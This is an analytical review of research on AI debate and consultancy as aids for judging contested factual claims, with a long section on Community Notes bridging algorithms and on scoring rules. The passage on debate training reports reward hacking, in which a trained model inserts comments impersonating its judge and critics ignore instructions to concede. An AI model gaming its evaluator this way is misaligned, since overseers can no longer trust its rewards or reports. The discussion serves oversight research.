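*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* began with COVID-19 claims that experts had labelled true or false by checking them against scientific papers. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen out claims that were vague or true only at a certain time. To pass, a claim also had to be verifiable from reliable sources and have a plausible false version. The researchers then narrowed the set by hand to 121 claims.

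These rules make sense for an experiment that scores accuracy, but they also remove many of the claims on which fact-checkers differ, since vague wording and timing are among the reasons their ratings differ. Some vaguely worded claims remained. One was that "stealth transmissions" play only a minor role in the spread of COVID-19, and two experts with the same infection data could disagree about what counts as minor.

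Carro and colleagues made a similar choice in their 2026 study, using ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. They explain that people hold stronger beliefs about politically polarised topics, but that those topics often lack an objective answer. Researchers could therefore measure whether debate changes people's minds about them, but not whether it improves their judgement.

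*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* studies a situation closer to a dispute between experts. It uses difficult exam questions on which two AI advisers give different answers, but only those where at least one of the answers matches the answer key.

### Sceptics, believers and COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

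Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence score. The judge then spent three rounds reading arguments from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant and asking them questions, before answering again. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges could not read the sources for themselves.

Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions. The debate sessions ended 10 points higher, or about 8 after allowing for their higher starting accuracy.

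Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both groups of judges. With a consultant, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3 to 64.3 percent. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics.

The advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). One chart's caption gives a p-value below 0.01, but a simple test on the session counts gives about 0.3, so the 0.2 given in the text is more believable. The difference between the two groups was also not significant (p = 0.13) in a model that allowed for each judge answering several times. So it is unclear whether debate's advantage depends on what the judge already believes.

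Consultancy changed judges' overall accuracy only slightly because the consultant was right about half the time, so two large effects nearly cancelled out. According to the paper's session counts, accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the consultant argued for the correct answer and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, one that was right about 70 percent of the time would do as well as debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the judge has little reason to trust a single AI.

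Debate also made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. Across all judges, confidence was a much better guide to accuracy after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50 percent confidence would score 0.25.

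The researchers did not randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy, which weakens the comparison between them. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Both practice and selection could have improved the debate results. Selection alone can't explain why the same people became more accurate during the debate sessions, but careful judges may gain more from any exchange. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the claims without AI help, so some of the gain might have come from reconsidering them.

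The researchers also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, which was right 69.8 percent of the time after a debate, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5 percent when they gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a particular human judge and the debaters knew these too. However, these personas were poor predictors of individual judges' decisions. GPT-4o agreed with the person it was imitating on only 66.1 percent of debated claims, and two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61 percent of the time if their errors were independent.

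### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having each person judge only one claim. They analysed the decisions of 507 people across five conditions. Participants first said what they believed about a general subject, such as whether anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, saw a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

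In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people (41.3 percent) chose the correct statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 percent) did afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. With a consultant, 41 of 80 people were right before and 39 after.

Some of the improvement may have come from guessing again. The debate group began below 50 percent, so even random switching would have raised its accuracy a little. If the 23 people who changed their answers had done so at random, about 14 would have corrected a mistake and 9 would have made a new one. In fact, 19 corrected a mistake and 4 made a new one, which suggests that debate did help. But with a margin of error of about 10 points, the group's final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than chance.

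Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. After debate, people's confidence helped indicate which answers were correct. In a larger sample that included people from the discussion groups, 75.0 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were correct, compared with 61.3 percent of all answers, but only 27.6 percent of answers were given with that much confidence.

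A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy on the second question was 58.4 percent, compared with 50.6 percent on the first question before they read the debate. Neither the difference between these figures nor the difference between 58.4 percent and chance was strong enough evidence that what people learned carried over to the second question.

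Carro and colleagues designed their debates to stop the two sides from converging on the same position, which they feared models trained to be truthful might do by using ambiguous wording. For example, in a debate about US policy on supersonic flight, the debater defending the false statement also had to maintain that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. This restriction was sensible for testing whether people can recognise a false position. But convergence could be useful when a claim is contested, because it might reveal that the two sides were answering different questions.

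The answer key was not fully reliable either. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no specialists checked them. The "true" statement about supersonic flight was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The "false" one was that the government supported exploratory research but later decided that commercial supersonic flight was not viable. The ban covered only flights over land, and the government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cut the funding in 1971. A fact-checker might therefore have qualified the first statement and found some truth in the second.

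### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. For the voting results, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate separately, then calculated how each group would have voted.

| Study and condition | Decisions | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: debate | 448 sessions | 63.2% | 70.1% |
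| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: consultancy | 448 sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |
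| Carro and colleagues: debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |

Confidence-weighted voting, which gives more weight to more confident judges, had the highest final accuracy of any method that Carro and colleagues tested with human judges, at 65.3 percent. But it produced only two more correct decisions than simple majority voting across 72 groups, 47 compared with 45 (62.5 percent). The gain from voting is about what one would expect from combining separate judgements. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, people were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. If three such people made independent errors, their majority would be right about 63 percent of the time.

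Discussing the debate did little to improve people's judgments. Of the 127 people who discussed it with one another, 80 were right before and 79 were right after. Among people who discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, but the change was not significant.

With AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent when the researchers gave it no belief beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to gain.

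Carro and colleagues then instructed some AI judges to hold a correct or a mistaken belief about the general subject. Debate slightly reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's initial belief in both cases. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when the belief was correct and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with its accuracy across both groups rising from 50.3 to 60.1 percent.

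Judges on panels of identical models tended to conform to the majority. In groups of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for those in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, 53.8 percent of minority judges switched, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion.

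In three-judge panels, minority judges who started with the correct general belief gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those who started with the mistaken belief adopted the correct answer only 17.7 percent of the time, so better arguments alone don't explain why minority judges changed their answers. In seven-judge panels drawn from a mix of five models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mix of models alone. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

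If AI panels judged contested claims, requiring them to agree could be particularly misleading. A developer who saw only a panel's single verdict would not know that a minority had given in to the majority.

### What makes debate useful to a weaker judge

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues report that in early experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) later found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better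 with debate than when answering alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines this harder case more closely, using programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge can see the whole problem, and neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong.

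Adding the critic raised the score in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, one judge had checked the answer itself in 67 to 82 percent of those without a critic but only 16 to 31 percent of those with one. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

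Both conditions are harder to meet on contested claims. A judge can run a program or test a rule on a puzzle, but the COVID-19 judges could not read the cited sources. Researchers can tell whether a critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge only if they know which answers are wrong. The evidence is also limited, coming from only five pairings, and the researchers did not test whether the pattern holds outside code and logic.

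In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method rather than as help with a single decision. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, a form of reward hacking. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did this almost every time.

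Training with a critic prevented much of this. The judge remained reliable for longer, and the model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training on the correct answers. The gain at the peak was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters for tasks without an answer key because a developer can't tell when to stop training.

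However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It also learned to object that problem statements were ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This seldom won a majority of the judge's votes on mathematics problems, but it might work much better on political claims, where more of the ambiguity is genuine.

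The critic's reward also overrode its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded every critic for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. By late in training, the critics rarely conceded. A debater trained this way would have little reason to admit that both sides of a contested claim had a point. But Kenton and colleagues say that subjective or ambiguous tasks may give different results from mathematics.

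### Debates without an answer key

Researchers can study debate without an answer key by measuring something other than accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four AI models which side they favoured, had the models debate one another, and used a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

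The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, where "lying" means arguing against one's own belief. This does not show that debate favours the truth, because a model can believe something false. When another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

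Other measurements showed problems with the debate itself. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour the second speaker. When researchers told a model that the judge would probably disagree with it, the model often chose to argue the judge's side instead of its own.

The judge also tended to choose the same side of a question no matter which models were arguing. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it was consistent in 84.5 percent of its judgements, whereas random choices would have given less than 60 percent. The researchers suggest that the judge's existing beliefs played a large part. Some dilemmas may also have had better arguments on one side.

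These questions were about values, so the results do not directly show how judges handle disputed facts. But the same checks would work on factual claims. If swapping the order of the speakers changes a verdict, researchers can tell that the judge was responding to something other than the evidence, even without knowing the correct answer.

### What carries over when experts differ

In an experiment with an answer key, accuracy means agreement with the key. Suppose one fact-checker rates a claim true and another rates it false, and a debate raises the share of lay judges who answer "true" from 40 to 60 percent. The same judgements would count as a 20-point gain in accuracy if the researcher used the first fact-checker's verdict as the key, and as a 20-point loss if the researcher used the second's.

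The judges in these experiments also lacked facts that the debaters could supply. Fact-checkers who disagree often already have the same facts, as Snopes and PolitiFact did over the congressional pay rise. A debate could teach a lay judge those facts, but the judge would still have to decide how much credit the claim deserved.

Existing results on debate are more relevant when fact-checkers disagree because one has missed evidence. In cases where Snopes and PolitiFact checked a rumour at different times, a debater could show the earlier fact-checker what had emerged since. Debate might also help a fact-checker who had misread a source. In both situations the claim has a single answer, and one side has information that the other needs.

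Letting the debaters change their minds might suit contested claims better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI advisers look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either can adopt the other's answer. AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 percent with standard debate. The method assumes that the advisers are generally honest. Both advisers can also settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Without an answer key, this looks the same as agreement on the right one.

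### The missing experiment

None of these experiments uses claims that fact-checkers disagree about. Researchers could build one that does from the 73 pairs in Lee and colleagues' data in which, on a strict reading, Snopes and PolitiFact may really have disagreed. They could compare these with 73 claims on similar subjects that both organisations rated the same, after checking by hand that those claims match.

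Before any debate, two people who could not see the ratings would write the exact question that each article answers. This would separate pairs in which the fact-checkers answered different questions from pairs in which they answered the same question differently. In the debates, one AI would argue from the Snopes article and the other from the PolitiFact article, so each would have a position that a professional had defended.

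The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four conditions:

- judging the claim without help
- reading both articles
- questioning a consultant
- following a debate

The second condition matters because two articles may be all a judge needs. Each judge could answer "true", "false" or "it depends on what the claim means", and would give a confidence score. Some judges should be fact-checkers from other organisations, since results from lay judges may not apply to experts.

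With ten judges for each claim in each condition, the experiment would need 5,840 judgements. If each took 11 minutes and judges earned $16 an hour, as participants in the COVID-19 study's initial survey did, the judgements would cost about $17,000. Professional fact-checkers would cost more. The larger problem is that each group has only 73 claims, so a percentage of claims would have a margin of error of up to 11 points, and the experiment could detect only large effects. The FACTors dataset could supply many more claims, but someone would first have to check the matches and verdicts.

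Accuracy would still be a reasonable measure for the claims the fact-checkers agreed on. For the others, the researchers could test whether judges became less confident, chose "it depends" more often, and correctly identified where the two articles disagreed. If judges were equally sure of a definite answer after both kinds of debate, debate would be obscuring the experts' disagreement.

The researchers should also run every debate several times, with new debaters and the speaking order reversed. Suppose ten fact-checkers who begin evenly split all answer "true" after one debate, and another ten all answer "false" after a second debate on the same claim. The debaters would have produced agreement through persuasion, and the verdict would be useless as a training signal, even though the first debate alone would have looked like a success.

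## What can replace a single correct answer?

No substitute for a single correct answer works on every contested claim. Wording a question exactly can remove disagreements about meaning, date and scope, but experts may still weigh the evidence differently. When they do, developers can let the judge answer "disputed", keep the full spread of verdicts, accept only what opposing groups agree on, or grade an answer on its evidence instead of its verdict. All four can produce a training signal, but a model can exploit most of them.

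### Ask an exact question

The senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative can be split into at least two exact questions. One is whether more than half of the people polled called themselves conservative. According to the poll, they did not. Another is whether conservatives were the largest group, and according to the same poll, they were. Fact-checkers who disagreed about the senator's claim would have little reason to disagree about either answer.

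Adding a date to the question can help in the same way. Snopes and PolitiFact rated the rumour about DMX's vaccination differently, but both would probably have agreed that nobody had produced good evidence for it by 12 April 2021. Most readers, however, wanted to know whether DMX had been vaccinated, and they couldn't learn that from an answer about the evidence available on that date.

Physicians in HealthBench disagreed more often on prompts that lacked context, which is some indirect evidence for this approach. But nobody rewrote the vague prompts to see whether the physicians would then agree, so the comparison shows only that vagueness and disagreement are correlated.

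Exact questions are the easiest option to train on, because they produce true-or-false labels that suit both human feedback and debate. However, whoever rewrites a vague question can decide its answer through the choice of wording. A developer who kept only the "more than half" question would teach the model that the senator was wrong. Users will also keep asking vague questions, so the model has to learn which reading they mean or when to ask them to clarify, and there is no set of correct answers for training it to make that choice.

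### Let the judge answer "unverifiable" or "disputed"

A claim is "unverifiable" if the evidence is missing and "disputed" if informed people read the available evidence differently. Developers should keep the two labels separate, because new evidence may settle an unverifiable claim but leave a disputed one unresolved. A judge who can use these labels doesn't have to guess, although the labels don't resolve the disagreement.

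Fact-checkers differ on whether to publish inconclusive verdicts. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. Some had abandoned claims for lack of information. Others thought an inconclusive verdict was still worth publishing, and one argued that "the lack of information is also information".

Deciding what counts as "mixed" is hard. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84 percent of the replies overall, but on 99 percent of those that both had called true or false. They only had to classify what Grok had written, which should be easier than deciding whether a claim itself is disputed.

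An AI system may also give inconclusive answers too often. Grok gave a mixed answer on 20 percent of the posts it responded to. When Wack and Warren gave Perplexity 200 of the claims on which Grok's answer was mixed, it reached a verdict on 167 and called 100 of those accurate. Either Grok hedged on many claims it could have settled, or Perplexity reached verdicts too readily.

Training can easily encourage this habit. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and r for answering "disputed". It does better by answering "disputed" whenever the chance that its verdict would be marked correct is below r. If that chance is 70 percent on every claim and r is 0.75, the model does best by never giving a verdict, averaging 0.75 points per claim instead of 0.70. If r is 0.5, answering "disputed" to a true-or-false question never raises its expected score, because its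 better guess is always at least 50 percent likely to be correct.

Human raters could unintentionally set r, the number of points for answering "disputed", too high. They may notice a confident mistake but have no reason to check whether a cautious answer was necessary. A developer can counter this by including claims with known answers and giving no points for answering "disputed" on them. On other claims, the model should earn points for "disputed" only if experts disagreed, so the developer needs verdicts from several experts on each one.

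### Keep the spread of expert answers

With several verdicts, a developer can use the split itself as the label. Suppose six of ten fact-checkers call a claim true and four call it false. The model reports a probability p that the claim is true, and the developer scores it against each verdict, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. If the score is the squared error, the average is

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24

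Lower scores are better, so the model does best by reporting 0.6. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the actual probabilities gives the best expected score. The remaining 0.24 comes from disagreement among the fact-checkers, and no model can reduce it.

| Model's probability of "true" | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
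| 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The choice of rule matters because some rules, such as absolute error, are not proper. Absolute error gives a better score to the model that reports 0.98, and the best score to one that reports 1. Training on it would hide the split, much as ordinary training on human feedback can.

This method records how much experts disagree, but not why. A 60–40 split among ten fact-checkers could come from two readings of the claim, from conflicting evidence, or from careless mistakes by four of them. If nine of the ten share an error, the best-scoring model assigns 90 percent probability to a false answer. The split also depends on which experts the developer asked.

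A small panel gives a rough estimate of how fact-checkers divide on any one claim. If 60 percent of all fact-checkers would call a claim true, a random panel of three would be unanimous 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). These errors tend to average out over many claims, but few claims have several independent checks.

A probability without an explanation may not help users much either. One fact-checker whom Warren and colleagues interviewed asked what the difference between 65 and 74 percent confidence meant. Another said an unexplained 70 percent would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers.

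*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related way to train models that write corrections for social media. The reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a correction, rather than one average preference. It would combine these predictions into a single score that favours corrections with support from several sides. X already uses a score of this kind to decide which corrections to display.

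### Require agreement between opposing camps

In Community Notes, users of X rate one another's proposed notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Originally, X displayed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable. A large group with the same politics could therefore get a note displayed. In February 2022 the company, then called Twitter, switched to a "bridging" algorithm, designed to find notes that people with different viewpoints consider helpful. Meta has since introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

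Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The general term, μ, is the overall tendency to rate notes favourably, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint terms, f_u and f_n, place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's own term, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

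The algorithm works out everyone's viewpoint from the ratings alone. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Ninety raters at −1 call a note helpful (1), and ten raters at +1 call it unhelpful (0). Under the old rule, X would have displayed the note. The new model can fit all the ratings by giving the note a viewpoint of −0.5, because 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the first group and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the second. The note's own term stays at 0, so X doesn't display it. If both groups had called the note helpful, viewpoint could not have explained the ratings, and the note's own term would have risen to about 0.5.

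The model also penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms, which favours explanations based on viewpoint. Before the final calculation, the 2022 version dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of the raters. The filters were meant to exclude careless users, but they could also exclude people who were consistently in the minority and right.

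The algorithm seems to choose more persuasive notes than the old rule did. In a December 2021 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note chosen by this type of algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 percent for notes chosen by the 84 percent rule.

The evidence on how the switch affected the notes themselves is less clear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) found that raters' estimated viewpoints were less sharply divided after the switch. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher average scores, but they judged only 160 notes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

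### Few notes, and late ones

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Only 10 percent ever appeared publicly, and 30.2 percent of those later disappeared as new ratings arrived. Once a note was visible, users who usually agreed with its author rated it favourably, while those who usually disagreed rated it unfavourably. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

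The share of notes with Helpful status was still low in October 2026. Wack and Warren report that it was 8.5 percent, or about 267,540 of the 3.13 million notes in the data X released that month. In nearly a fifth of all notes, the writer judged the post not misleading, and X's rules don't allow it to display those notes, however well people rate them.

Notes also arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, by which time most reposting is over. Wack and Warren found that on posts users had asked Grok about, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question, while Grok's median response time was 59 seconds.

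### Notes written by AI

X began letting AI systems write Community Notes in September 2025, but only people can rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the daily number of helpful notes had risen by 86 percent a year later. In June 2026, one AI system, the team's own Community Writer, produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated helpful.

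Community Writer shows that agreement between camps can be used to train a model. Its developers trained one of its two writing models on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. They also trained one model to predict whether a draft will earn Helpful status and another to withdraw notes that are unlikely to earn it, sometimes after only three ratings.

AI-written fact-checking notes can appeal to people with different political views. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, published 1,614 AI-written notes on X and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, although the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones (13 percent compared with 18 percent), at least partly because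 the AI notes usually came later and received fewer ratings.

A more collaborative format has done worse so far. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to users' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made these notes more helpful, but only 1.8 percent reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. Lack of attention was probably a major reason, since the median collaborative note had only five raters.

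The rewards for AI writers may also lead them to skip claims that people are likely to disagree about, which is another way of overusing "disputed". X sets each writer's daily limit by its success rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a 10 percent success rate can submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20 percent can submit 500. Community Writer therefore uses a model to skip posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note. In its largest feed, this filter passed 17 percent of posts. The feed had covered 73 percent of the posts that had received a helpful human note, and the filter cut that to 56 percent.

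### Agreement between camps is not truth

Opposing camps can agree on a false claim or disagree about a true one. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, warns that bridging algorithms may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious. Li and colleagues add that AI writers could learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. A vague note might win approval from both camps because each reads it differently.

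The best reply is that opponents are less likely than allies to make the same mistake. Suppose a false note flatters the left, so 80 percent of left-leaning raters approve of it but only 10 percent of right-leaning raters do. If raters judge independently, two left-leaning raters would both approve of it 64 percent of the time, but one rater from each side would both approve only 8 percent of the time. Now suppose 60 percent of each side would approve of an accurate note. Any two raters would both approve of that note 36 percent of the time. A pair from opposite sides would therefore approve of the accurate note 4.5 times as often as the false one, while two left-leaning raters would approve of the false note more often than the accurate one.

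This reply works for partisan mistakes, but not for mistakes that both camps find plausible. If 70 percent of each side believed the false note, a pair from opposite sides would both approve of it 49 percent of the time, more often than they would both approve of the accurate one.

In practice, displayed notes seem to be fairly accurate. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Matthew Allen and colleagues rated 97 percent of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined as entirely accurate. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6 percent of those it rated true, so about four in five of the posts with a displayed note were ones Grok rated false. Grok makes mistakes too, and more than a third of the displayed notes on posts it rated true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

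These results don't cover accurate notes that divided the camps and were never displayed. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* reported 80 percent agreement between contributors and linked professional fact-checks, but that figure covered all notes, displayed or not, so it doesn't test the bridging rule.

Raters also divide along lines other than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second viewpoint scale improved its predictions of new ratings. They interpret this scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second scale, but 11.7 percent of those that were most divisive on it.

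Adding the second scale to the model would not automatically get the divisive notes accepted, because their own terms stayed low. Some of them may have been less helpful. But trust in institutions matters for many factual disputes, since fact-checkers rely heavily on official data. A rule that requires agreement between people who trust such data and people who don't may reject notes because they cite the best available source.

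A developer can therefore treat a displayed note as evidence that a correction is sound, but should not label undisplayed notes as wrong. X also can't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, so training data drawn only from displayed notes would contain many successful corrections and almost no successful confirmations.

### Judge the evidence, or write a longer verdict

Some fact-checkers avoid forcing a complicated claim into one category. Warren and colleagues report that Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy publish verdicts of one or more sentences, so they can specify which parts of a claim are true. A verdict on the claim that Congress raised its pay could read, "Congress did not vote to raise its members' salaries, which have not changed since 2009, but a 2022 spending bill increased their office budgets." Snopes and PolitiFact could probably both have accepted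 that sentence, although they gave the claim different ratings.

A longer verdict works particularly well when rating scales don't match or a claim has several parts. It can also state two readings of an ambiguous claim. One of the fact-checkers interviewed said that labels such as "half-true" make reality "much simpler than it is". The same fact-checker warned that the choice of words in a longer verdict could manipulate readers' emotions. Readers may also remember only whether the verdict said "true" or "false".

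Judges can also assess how an answer reaches its verdict. All ten fact-checkers told Warren and colleagues that it was important to link to the sources and tools behind a fact-check, so that readers could repeat it. One said that the arguments listed in an article's opening summary must together justify the final rating, and that the team keeps working on the article if they don't.

For training, a developer could turn this into a series of smaller questions:

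- Does the source exist?
- Does it say what the answer claims?
- Does it cover the right period?
- Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

Most of these questions are much closer to having a single answer than "is the claim true?", and software can already check some of them. Before a new AI writer can publish notes on X, at least 95 percent of its recent trial notes must have working links. Community Writer also compares screenshots of a post with screenshots of the sources. If a draft says a photograph is out of context, the source must contain that exact photograph.

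Approval from opposing camps is a different target from good evidence. De and colleagues looked at 285 revisions of collaborative notes that used at least one suggestion from a user. Ratings did not improve significantly more when the suggestions were verifiable, for example because they included a link. Training a model only to please raters might therefore do little to improve its sources.

Judging the reasoning also has weaknesses. A published explanation is much tidier than the research behind it, and some of the fact-checkers admitted relying partly on instinct. An AI system could likewise learn to write a well-sourced argument for a verdict it had reached another way. It could also pass every check on its sources while leaving out an inconvenient fact. For example, the sentence about Congress would be just as accurate if it left out the office budgets.
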